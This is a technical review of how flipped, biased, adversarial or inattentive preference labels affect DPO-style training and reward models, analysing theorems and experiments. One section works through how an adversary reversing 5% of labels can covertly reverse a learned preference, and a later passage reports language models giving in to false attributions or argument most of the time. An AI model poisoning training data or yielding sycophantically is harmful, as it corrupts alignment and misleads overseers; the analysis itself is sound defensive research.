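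(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ·pⱼ.

The sideways parts point in independent random directions, so every product with i ≠ j has an expected value of zero. Only the n terms with i = j remain, which gives

expected squared length = E(1 − a²)/n ≈ 2(1 − a₀²)/N.

The typical length is therefore √(2(1 − a₀²)/N), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Flipping labels reverses some of the pᵢ but does not affect this calculation. At γ = 2, the typical length is 0.011 with 10,000 labels, while the lemma's limit is 0.0004. With a million labels, the typical length is 0.0011 and the limit is 0.000004. In high dimensions the length is rarely far from its typical value, so it almost always exceeds the lemma's limit in these cases.

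The theorem appears to still hold in the same form. A standard concentration inequality for random directions should give a limit proportional to √(log N/N) with the same failure probability, and the lemma already allows for errors of that order in the component along the mean.

At γ = 2, ε = 0.2 and N = 10,000, the sideways part is about 3% as long as the part along the mean. It lowers the cosine between the class average and its mean direction by only about 0.0005, while the lemma allows the cosine for the whole boundary to fall by 0.47. A corrected proof might need only small changes to its constants, and N would still grow in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to a logarithmic factor. This is only a sketch of the repair.

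### Experiments on artificial embeddings

Im and Li tested the theorem on artificial embeddings with 512 dimensions, drawn from the von Mises–Fisher distribution that the theorem assumes. They trained a linear model with two outputs for 10 epochs using DPO, IPO and SLiC, and measured its accuracy on 2,000 new samples. In one set of runs they used 2,000 training samples and varied γ from 1/8 to 2. In another they fixed γ at 1/2 and used 200, 600 or 2,000 training samples. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025 and averaged 100 trials at each setting.

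For random flips, the class means were 120° apart, which is too close for the angle condition. For uncertain labels, they were 180° apart, which violates the tan φ condition. The number of samples was also far too small. Even with γ = 2 and opposite means, the theorem's upper limit on the flip rate at N = 2,000 is about −197 (calculated for this reference), and no flip rate can be negative.

The results still followed the predicted pattern. Risk stayed near zero over a wide range of flip rates for highly concentrated classes, while accuracy began to fall at lower flip rates for less concentrated ones. With more samples, the decline also began at a higher flip rate. Near ε = 0.5, accuracy fell almost linearly toward 50%.

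The simple averaging model from earlier explains why so few samples were enough. For 2,000 samples and means 120° apart, it predicts over 99.9% accuracy at γ = 1/2, even with 40% of labels flipped. At γ = 1/8, it predicts 87% with no flips, 84% at ε = 0.2 and 70% at ε = 0.4 (calculated for this reference). The experiments therefore support the roles of N, γ and ε in the theorem but show that its required sample sizes are much too high.

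The straight line near ε = 0.5 is weaker evidence for the theorem's account of concentration and separation, because it follows from the symmetry argument however the embeddings are arranged.

### Experiments on Llama models

Im and Li then trained language models on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain yes-or-no statements like the earlier example about risk. Their earlier paper reports 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that do not. They trained on 90% of these, or about 900 statements per persona, and tested on the rest.

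Im and Li chose two behaviours that differ in separation, measured as the distance between the mean embeddings of the positive and negative statements. In Llama-3.1-8B this distance was 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades", which are bargains between parties who cannot communicate. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and averaged 10 runs at each setting. They updated every layer of the model, whereas the theorem covers only updates to the last layer.

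Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the well-separated behaviour than on the poorly separated one, then fell more steeply as the flip rate neared 0.5. On the poorly separated behaviour, accuracy soon began to decline almost linearly as the flip rate rose. DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed this difference.

The evidence that separation is the cause is limited. The two behaviours also differ in subject and wording, and either difference could affect how easily a model learns them. Each test set has only about 100 statements, so one accuracy measurement near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points (calculated for this reference). Averaging 10 runs reduces that error only if the runs use different test statements.

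For the tests with uncertain labels, Im and Li trained a linear classifier on the embeddings and used its scores as the true reward. They then found the ω that gave each average rate of wrong labels. A rate of 20% required ω ≈ 3.7 for the poorly separated behaviour and ω ≈ 20.3 for the well-separated one, so the classifier's reward gaps must be several times wider for the well-separated behaviour. Because the rewards come from the embeddings, this experiment cannot distinguish the effect of a wide reward gap from that of separation in embeddings.

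### Real class means are close in angle

The distances of 5.1 and 18.3 are small compared with the length of the embeddings, which Im and Li found to average 139.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation of the length was below 1% of the average, which supports their decision to model embeddings as points on a sphere. The average cosine between an embedding and its class mean was 0.956.

If the distances refer to these same embeddings, the two class means are about 2° apart for the first behaviour and 8° for the second (calculated for this reference). The theorem requires them to be more than 156° apart.

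An average cosine of 0.956 corresponds to γ ≈ 22, far above the values in the artificial data, but the high cosine mostly reflects what all the statements have in common, such as the wording of the question. Im and Li had already found that in Llama-2-7B, statements from different personas have very similar embeddings because they share a large common component. After they subtracted this component, the remaining parts for different personas were nearly perpendicular.

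The concentration is more useful when measured after subtracting the midpoint between the two class means from every embedding. The means then point in exactly opposite directions, and the concentration falls to about 0.12 for the poorly separated behaviour and 0.46 for the well-separated one. These values are close to the 1/8 and 1/2 of the artificial data (calculated for this reference, assuming that the average cosine applies to both behaviours).

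DPO does not subtract the midpoint, however, and the shared component can dominate its first training step. Take the well-separated behaviour with 450 positive and 450 negative training statements, and suppose that random flips hit 84 positive statements and 96 negative ones. A difference of 12 is typical at ε = 0.2. More recorded labels now favour "Yes" than "No", so the signed average contains a small multiple of the shared component:

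m = 0.027 × (shared component) + 0.6 × (half the difference between class means).

The shared component has a length of about 133, while half the difference has a length of 9. For a typical negative statement, the product of m with the embedding is about 472 − 50 = 422. This is positive, so the model prefers "Yes". After the first step it prefers "Yes" for almost every statement, and its accuracy is about 50%. A difference of two flips between the classes is enough to cause this, and about nine out of ten training sets have at least that much imbalance (calculated for this reference).

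Longer training can correct the problem. Once the model prefers "Yes" for everything, pairs labelled "No" have lower margins, so DPO gives them more weight and pushes the shared component back. But this correction turns the boundary by a large angle, and the proof relies on the boundary hardly turning. The robustness of the Llama models must therefore come partly from something outside the proof, such as this later correction or changes in the embeddings.

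### One behaviour and one-token answers

The theorem covers a single pair of classes, but a preference dataset usually mixes many kinds of prompts. Im and Li tested mixtures in their earlier paper by training all the layers of Llama-2-7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas with clean labels. Over the same number of training steps, learned margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements. Their earlier theorem also weakens as the number of personas grows. A training schedule suited to one behaviour can therefore be too short for a mixture, though these results do not show how the tolerance for flips changes.

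Longer responses depart further from the theorem's conditions, because the two responses to a prompt no longer share one embedding. In the equations Im and Li derived for this case, a training token's influence on a new token depends on how similar their embeddings are, whether they are the same token, and the probability the model already assigns to each. Im and Li call a strong guarantee for such responses "highly non-trivial".

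*Unintentional Unalignment* proposes a measure that does cover long responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let v_w be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and v_l the corresponding sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = v_w·v_l − |v_w|².

A higher CHES score means the two responses are more similar, which raises the risk that DPO will make the preferred response less likely. For a one-token answer, v_w and v_l are the same vector, so the score is zero for all of Im and Li's pairs, however well separated the classes are (calculated for this reference). CHES compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas Im and Li's separation compares prompts that call for different answers. A low CHES score therefore does not imply a low preference risk.

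With long responses, a model can also rank well but generate bad text. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. On 600 new lists, the model put the right response first 99.5% of the time, but almost every text it generated repeated the meaningless token "textt". Training had shifted the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses by nearly the same vector. In four collapsing runs, this shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of response but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7, so it had little effect on the ranking loss.

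The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models. These tests used a loss that scored each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Ordinary DPO did not cause a collapse even with three times the basic training budget, although it produced a milder shared shift. The experiments did not include flipped labels, so they did not measure tolerance to noise. But they show that even if Im and Li's theorem extended to long responses, its guarantee on preference risk would not protect the generated text.

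### Training past the early phase

The theorem's time limit is very short. Its angle condition requires δ to be below 0.01, and under DPO no learned margin can exceed about δ within that limit. With unlimited data and ε = 0.2, the margin for a clear-cut pair eventually settles at 1.39. The guarantee therefore covers only the period when the margin is still less than 1% of that value (calculated for this reference).

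The time limit also assumes embeddings of length one. At a length of 140, margins grow about 19,500 times as fast under plain gradient descent, and the limit shrinks by the same factor. With Im and Li's settings for the Llama models, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10^(−5.5), DPO would have to stop after about 16 updates even with the largest possible δ (calculated for this reference). The main text describes one pass through the data and the hyperparameter table gives two, so with batches of 100 they made 9 or 18 updates, which is close to the limit. But they trained every layer and used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update, so the limit does not apply directly.

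Longer training does not necessarily reverse the ranking. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tracks the margin for a single prompt with two possible responses, averaged over the random flips. In this report's notation, DPO's learned margin settles at log((1 − ε)/ε), as before, and IPO's at (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.3 at ε = 0.2. Both are positive whenever ε is below one half, so the model keeps the two responses in the right order however long training lasts. Without flips, DPO's margin keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

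Xu and colleagues fitted one constant to the margins from clean training data and kept it fixed for noisy data. They report an error of about 8% in the predicted behaviour under noise. But the averaging step assumes that correct and flipped labels for the same pair balance each other, which cannot happen when each pair has only one label.

Repeated rounds of training can increase the damage from label noise. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), three rounds of DPO on HH-RLHF raised the win rate from 58.2% to 63.9% without added noise, but lowered it from 49.2% to 42.8% at a noise ratio of 0.7. If that ratio is the share of reversed labels, most labels were wrong, and we would expect a model that learned them well to get worse.

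A developer who wants to stop early also needs to know when to stop. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate, and that checkpoints with higher losses generally won more often. It concludes that stopping by held-out loss doesn't prevent over-optimization, in which further training on the preference data makes the responses worse. This result does not contradict Im and Li's theorem, because win rate and preference risk are different measures, but the usual rule of stopping at the lowest held-out loss may end training at the wrong point.

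### Separation as a diagnostic

Im and Li suggest that developers examine their embeddings before training. If the classes are concentrated and well separated, standard DPO may tolerate the noise. If not, a noise-aware method is safer. The check requires only one pass through the untrained model.

The raw distance between class means is hard to interpret on its own because doubling the length of every embedding doubles the distance without making the classes easier to distinguish. The separations Im and Li give for three models are therefore comparable only if the models' embeddings have similar lengths and spreads. The angle between the means isn't a good substitute because the shared component makes it small for every behaviour.

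Dividing the distance between the means by the spread of the embeddings along the line connecting them avoids both problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, each embedding lies about 41 units from its class mean. If this spread were equal in all 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation in each would be only 0.64, so even the means that are 5.1 units apart would be separated by about eight standard deviations. The best boundary would then misrank about four statements in 100,000 (calculated for this reference). Real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a developer has to measure the spread along this line.

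Noisy labels also distort the measurement. If a developer groups prompts by their recorded labels, random flips mix the two groups and multiply the distance between their means by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, a true distance of 18.3 would appear as 11.0, and one of 5.1 as 3.1. Chance adds to the measured distance. With 450 prompts in each group, two groups with no real difference would still appear about 2.7 apart, and with 50 in each, about 8 apart (calculated for this reference). A small sample can therefore make a poorly separated behaviour look better separated than it is.

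The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by training a simple classifier on the embeddings of some prompts and measuring its accuracy on others with carefully checked labels. This directly shows how well the embeddings distinguish the classes, even if the embeddings are unevenly spread. The test still requires prompts that fall into two classes. General preference data have no such classes because each prompt comes with its own two responses, so the developer would have to use the embeddings of whole responses instead.

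### What the theorem establishes

Im and Li's result about flip rates near one half holds for their linear model. Their limit on how far the boundary turns also holds for last-layer training with sufficiently small steps. The main bound on preference risk needs a corrected lemma, and even then it would apply only to datasets that are far larger than any in use and whose class means are almost opposite.

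The relationship between the required number of labels and the flip rate has broader support, from both the averaging model and the lower bounds for linear learners. In language models, the link between wider separation and greater tolerance of flips was observed in two behaviours with one-token answers. The theorem offers a possible explanation for this link but does not prove it for those models.

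## Errors that depend on the pair or are chosen by an adversary

Random flips weaken the evidence equally in every pair but leave it favoring the correct answer, so more labels can usually average them out. Pair-dependent noise and adversarial flips can make the evidence favor a wrong answer, in which case more labels make the learner more certain of that answer.

### Annotators who favour longer answers

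Suppose the better response in every pair is one step more accurate than the other. In 90% of pairs it is also one step longer, and annotators err 5% of the time. In the other 10% it is one step shorter, and annotators err 60% of the time because they tend to favour longer answers. The average error rate is only 10.5%.

A linear reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for length can match both kinds of pair exactly. With unlimited labels, its weights satisfy

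accuracy + length = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

accuracy − length = log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41,

which gives 1.27 for accuracy and 1.67 for length. The model values an extra step of length more than an extra step of accuracy, and it misranks every pair in which the better response is shorter. The chance that it ranks those pairs correctly is about 27% with 100 labels in total, 2% with 1,000 and less than one in a billion with 10,000. Its preference risk approaches 10%, or 50% if half the test pairs are of this kind. Random flips at the same average rate would leave the weight for length at zero (calculated for this reference).

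Building the average flip rate into the loss makes the error worse. Robust DPO with a rate of 10.5% would move the learned margin on the misjudged pairs from −0.41 to −0.52, because it treats the annotators' bias as a true preference that flips have weakened. A model that couldn't detect length would rank everything correctly, because it would pool both kinds of pair and 89.5% of all labels favour accuracy (calculated for this reference), but language models can detect length easily.

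### An adversary with 5% of the labels

The averaging learner from earlier represents each pair by an embedding difference, preferred minus rejected, with spread τ in every direction. Take one feature, such as how well a response cites its sources, and suppose that better responses lead on it by a modest 0.1τ on average. An adversary reverses the 5% of labels on the pairs where the preferred response leads most. Those leads average about 2.16τ, and reversing a difference changes it by twice its size, so the overall average moves by

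2 × 0.05 × 2.16τ ≈ 0.22τ.

The average lead falls from 0.1τ to −0.12τ, and the learner now penalizes citing sources. Random flips at 5% would have reduced the lead only to 0.09τ. Chance error in this average is about 0.03τ with 1,000 pairs and 0.001τ with a million, but the adversary's shift is 0.22τ in both cases. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the attack. If the other features separate the responses well, with an overall S of 2, the preference risk rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point (calculated for this reference).

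Limiting the influence of extreme pairs would reduce the shift, but no method is safe from such an adversary. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on 10% of pairs, and clean labels always follow the correct one. If an adversary reverses a random half of the labels on those pairs (5% of the dataset), the labels on those pairs become random. The dataset then looks the same whichever rule is correct, so any method can only guess between the rules, however large N is.

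### Bounds for corrupted and private labels

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* proves upper bounds for this kind of adversary, who inspects the dataset and then sets up to a share ψ of the labels at will. The analysis covers linear reward models and log-linear DPO policies. It also allows for privacy through randomised response, which adds random flips at a known rate ε. If the adversary acts before the privacy flips, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

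(C/s) · [√ψ + √((d + log(1/δ))/N) / (1 − 2ε)].

If the adversary acts after them, the bound is

(C/(s(1 − 2ε))) · [√ψ + √((d + log(1/δ))/N)].

Here C is a constant and s is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Both bounds also have a regularization term that can shrink as N grows, but the √ψ term does not shrink. Without privacy flips, √ψ exceeds the sampling term once N passes about d/ψ, which is 82,000 pairs for 4,096 features and a 5% share (calculated for this reference, ignoring constants and δ). More labels beyond that improve the guarantee very little.

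The order matters because the learner must undo the privacy flips by magnifying the remaining signal. Suppose 70% of people prefer response a, the privacy flip rate is 0.4, and the adversary can switch 5% of all labels from a to b. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how the share of labels that favour a changes.

| Stage | Adversary acts first | Privacy flips come first |
|---|---|---|
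| True share | 70% | 70% |
| After the first step | 65% | 54% |
| After the second step | 53% | 49% |
| After the learner's correction | 65% | 45% |

When the adversary tampers with labels before the privacy flips, the flips shrink the tampering along with the true signal, and the correction restores both to their original size. When the adversary tampers with labels after the flips, the correction multiplies the tampering by 1/(1 − 2ε) = 5 and reverses the preference. A dishonest annotator whose answers pass through the privacy procedure can therefore do less damage than an intruder who edits the stored private labels.

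It is still partly unknown how tight the bounds are. The known lower bound for corruption is proportional to ψ, not √ψ. If the training pairs vary by at least ξ in every direction, there is an upper bound proportional to ψ/ξ, but ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With 4,096 features and a corrupted share of 5%, this upper bound is larger than any error possible in the model class (calculated for this reference, ignoring constants). The paper conjectures that the extra factor for late tampering is unavoidable in this setting, and that its square root might be enough otherwise.

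The theorem also applies to robust DPO. For random flips alone, it improves the general guarantee on the reward shortfall from a rate of N^(−1/4) to N^(−1/2). Against an adversary, robust DPO still has an error that does not vanish as N grows.

In an experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, robust DPO did better when the corruption came before the privacy noise than after it, as predicted. The difference grew with stronger privacy. But the set-up left more wrong labels when the corruption came last. With 10% corruption and ε = 0.4, for example, 46% of labels would be wrong instead of 42% (calculated for this reference). The corruption also hit a random subset of labels, so the experiment doesn't test an adversary who chooses labels carefully.

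Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, extended the theory beyond linear models. They replaced the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If a model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.001, the logistic loss is 6.9, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The squared loss never exceeds 1. Their adversary is weaker. Each label has a fixed chance of coming from an arbitrary source, which can differ between pairs but can't depend on the other labels. Tampering after the privacy flips again gives worse bounds than tampering before them. If a trusted developer instead holds the raw labels and protects privacy during training, the harm from privacy and the harm from tampering merely add up.

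### Inattentive annotators

No one needs to be malicious or biased for labels to mislead. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator with limited attention by

log-odds of preferring a = c + G × (reward gap),

where G measures how much of the gap the annotator notices and c is any pull unrelated to quality, such as a habit of choosing the first response. Both can vary between pairs. An even split of votes may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that few people spotted. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

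Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most labels on every pair are right. In an example from Xing, the true rewards are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. At one setting, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is easier to see next to B. If annotators compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. With C's reward set to 0, a Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.11 and A 0.98 (calculated for this reference). Comparing all pairs equally often prevented such reversals when flips were random, but it doesn't prevent this one.

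A different model or a larger dataset can't fix this in general, because the labels determine only the sum c + G × gap. For any set of rewards, some combination of pulls and attention levels reproduces the same votes. Even if all the pulls are zero, a strong preference with low attention can produce the same votes as a weak preference with high attention.

When attention is known and positive, the problem is one of cost. The information that a label carries about the reward gap is proportional to G². Xing proves that to tell a gap of +g from −g with an error probability of at most α, any method needs at least

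4(1 − 2α)²/(G²g²)

labels. For a gap of 1 and an error probability of 5%, that is about 320 labels at G = 0.1 and 32,000 at G = 0.01 (calculated for this reference). With G = 0, no number is enough. A related bound covers methods that choose their own comparisons and must pick the right reward function from a list. They too are limited by the total information in the labels, so choosing comparisons cleverly can't replace attention.

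The evidence from real preference votes is modest. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and looked for cycles that no single score per model could produce. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008), so a single score per model fits well but not perfectly. Uneven attention could explain the excess cycles, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts. The excess also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side.

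In a perceptual task, 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold, which corresponds to a 36-fold difference in information per label on close calls (calculated for this reference). They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none. Annotation platforms could record response times to help distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden flaws, although response times for long texts may not follow the same pattern.

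### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

Since the labels alone can't separate preferences from errors, every method of recovery has to add an assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that observable features of a pair predict whether its label is wrong. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates

η = σ(weights × features),

where the features describe the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the model finds them, and the model's own implicit rewards. It then uses the same loss as Unbiased DPO, with η in place of a single rate. At a margin of zero, the push towards a pair's label shrinks as η rises. It reaches zero at η = 0.5, and at η = 0.6 it is −0.10, so the pair now counts against its own label (calculated for this reference). Training alternates between the flip model and the language model after a warm-up phase.

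Two theorems support the method. If the flip model is right, the best language model under the corrected loss is the same as with clean labels. If the language model's preferences are right, gradient descent quickly finds the best flip model. Each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't guarantee that a developer can learn both from scratch. A model that reverses every preference and treats most labels as wrong can also fit the data equally well, because the recorded probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and η becomes 1 − η (derived for this reference). Only the starting point or outside knowledge can rule out this reversed solution.

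The table shows the share of clean UltraFeedback test pairs that a model with one billion parameters ranked correctly.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9% and the best alternative reached 66.6%. However, the flips suited the method because the experimenters assigned each pair a flip probability using a logistic rule built from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO can use. They then reversed exactly the labels whose flip probability was above a threshold. FA-DPO used only the length features in these runs, so the match wasn't perfect, but the errors were far more predictable than most human mistakes.

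The length features would not fix the first example in this section. They record how much the lengths differ but not whether the better response is the shorter one, so they give both kinds of pair the same flip probability.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume instead that each annotator has a fixed reliability v, the probability that a label from that person is correct. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

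w = pv / (pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)).

The method trains on the recorded label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w, then moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of that person's labels. With v = 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model is undecided and 0.08 if it assigns a probability of only 1% to the recorded preference.

When v is above one half, w is always larger than p, so even with such a low weight the update still moves weakly towards the recorded label. Cao and colleagues describe the low weight as turning the update towards the opposite preference, but this happens only for annotators who are wrong more often than right. With v held fixed, the update is identical to that of Unbiased DPO with a flip rate of 1 − v (derived for this reference).

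With unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences, the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. This guarantee does not cover the policy. In a test with a small model and synthetic noise, the estimates stayed close to the true values even though the model was imperfect. However, the method gives each annotator a single reliability, which assumes that their errors are random. If every annotator favours longer answers, the method cannot represent that bias.

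On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a reference model, the method raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The training data didn't identify annotators, so these runs used one reliability for all of them. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 percentage points, so knowing who gave each label brought no obvious extra benefit. The Mistral result also depended on the starting reliability, with a win rate of 35.5% at 0.9 but about 31% at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99.

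### Setting aside uninformative pairs

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, estimates whether each pair's label is clean, flipped or tied by comparing the pair's learned margin with recent ones. The tie part of the loss is log(1 + e^|z|), which is lowest at a margin of zero. The method runs plain DPO for the first 7% of training and then phases in the corrections, giving more weight to pairs where one of the three explanations stands out.

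Unlike RE-PO, this method can reverse an update without assuming that the annotator is usually wrong. But because it compares each pair's margin with recent margins, a pair whose margin is far below average can look flipped even when the model agrees with its label.

Cho and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee. They compared six methods with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, mostly with a reward model as the judge. A score of 50 means no difference from plain DPO.

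| Method | All 57 | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5 | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| Robust DPO | 55.5 | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| RE-PO | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 |

PLC-DPO made almost no difference on the comparatively clean Nectar and ORPO-mix datasets. RE-PO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 didn't carry over to these tests, although different settings might have improved its results.

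To test the tie category, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses. PLC-DPO's score against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3 to 68.5, and RE-PO's rose from 46.8 to 51.6. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing the tie category lowered the average score only from 59.0 to 57.6, while removing the flip category lowered it to 51.6. The tie weight was only slightly higher for MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie (0.100) than for pairs on which they agreed (0.081).

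Setting a pair aside prevents an arbitrary update but doesn't recover a preference that annotators missed. A pair with a hidden flaw may be classed as a tie and go uncorrected.

### Whether a model can judge its own labels

All three methods use the model being trained to help judge which labels are reliable. As in the earlier Canberra example, a model that has learned a mistake may treat the labels that would correct it as unreliable. On the misjudged pairs in the length example, a model fitted to the biased labels gives a correct label a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. With a reliability of 0.9, RE-PO would estimate an 86% chance that a correct label is right and a 93% chance that a wrong one is right (calculated for this reference).

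Cho and colleagues tested for this kind of self-confirmation. With 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave flipped pairs an average flip weight of 0.47 and unmodified pairs 0.20. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmodified one 73% of the time. On clean pairs, the flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. If early mistakes were reinforcing themselves, delaying the corrections should have helped the method find flips, but extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure almost unchanged. The average benchmark score did rise, from 71.0 to 73.6.

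Other results suggest that early judgements matter. With neither the warm-up nor the confidence weighting, PLC-DPO scored 48.9, slightly worse than plain DPO. On HH-Golden with a 20% flip rate, FA-DPO ranked 97–99% of test pairs correctly with a warm-up and 77–85% without one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could trust wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned, but they saw no such failure in their experiments, which started from instruction-tuned models with reasonable preferences.

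These tests show that a model can often detect flips that conflict with what it has learned from other pairs. The objection concerns flips that match a mistake the model already makes, and the experimenters did not design the flips to do this. Agreement with a separate reward model is only partly reassuring, since both models may favour longer answers.

Carefully checked labels can provide the missing evidence. In the length example, about 270 checked pairs of the misjudged kind would distinguish an error rate of 60% from one of 50%, with a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion either way. A developer can't pick out those pairs in advance, because doing so requires knowing which response is better. Since such pairs make up 10% of the data, the audit would need to cover about 2,700 pairs (calculated for this reference with a normal approximation).

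## What label-flipping experiments on language models show

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly match the theory. Accuracy falls slowly at first, then steeply as the flip rate nears one half. There is less evidence on the effect of dataset size, because most of these experiments use a fixed number of pairs.

### Accuracy on noisy test labels

Suppose a model ranks 90% of new pairs correctly, but random flips have reversed a quarter of the test labels. The earlier identity for flipped training labels applies here too:

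measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy,

which gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. Even a perfect model would score only 75%. Differences between models shrink by half, so detecting them takes about four times as many test pairs.

A researcher who flips labels before setting aside a test set will therefore measure lower accuracy even if the flips don't harm the model. Solving the equation for true accuracy corrects this, but only if ε is known and the test errors are random. If the annotators of both the training set and the test set favour long answers, mistakes that the model makes because it learned this bias will be counted as correct.

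Test sets contain wrong labels even when nobody adds any. We estimated earlier from agreement figures that 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong. If that estimate is right and the errors are random, a measured accuracy of 67% on this dataset means a true accuracy of about 84%.

### People who miss a swapped choice

Wu's experiment tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice while seeing only one response. In four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected.

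Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and she or he praised it as specific and accurate.

The justification matched the substituted response in only 21% of swapped trials. In 34.5% it matched the response the person had originally chosen, and in another 35.5% it was too vague to classify. Some participants may therefore have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap, or noticed it without objecting.

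The experiment shows that written justifications are a poor safeguard against a fault that reverses labels. The 91% of missed swaps is not an error rate for preference labels. An annotation platform normally records the choice before asking for a justification, so the label would still be correct.

Wu then tried a similar manipulation on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025. After each model chose a response and explained why, the experimenter calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. When the first answer gave no reasons for the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other response, the median model gave in 91.4% of the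 time. Labels from AI judges can therefore depend heavily on how someone phrases a follow-up question.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the main noise experiment, Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu repeated each setting with five random seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and three for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

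DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The table compares its drops in accuracy with those given by the formula for the averaging learner described earlier. The formula's two unknowns were set to match the results at 0% and 30% (calculated for this reference, taking the accuracy without swaps as 67.4%).

| Labels swapped | Measured loss of accuracy | Loss according to the formula |
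|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points (fitted) |
| 40% | Not tested | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 17.4 points |

The agreement is close for such a simple model. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the true losses are about twice as large as the measured ones, or 9 points when 30% of the labels are swapped.

As more labels were swapped, the learned margins shrank much sooner than accuracy fell. The average margin had halved by the time 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu interprets this as a loss of half the reward signal that the usual accuracy test barely detects. But halving every reward doesn't change any ranking, so shrinkage alone doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong preferences.

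With unlimited data, random flips should halve a small margin at ε = 0.25. Random flips also cap the log-odds, so a margin of 3 should halve at about ε = 0.15 (calculated for this reference). DeBERTa's figure is between these two values, but Gemma's is above both, so the formula for unlimited data and complete training doesn't describe Gemma well.

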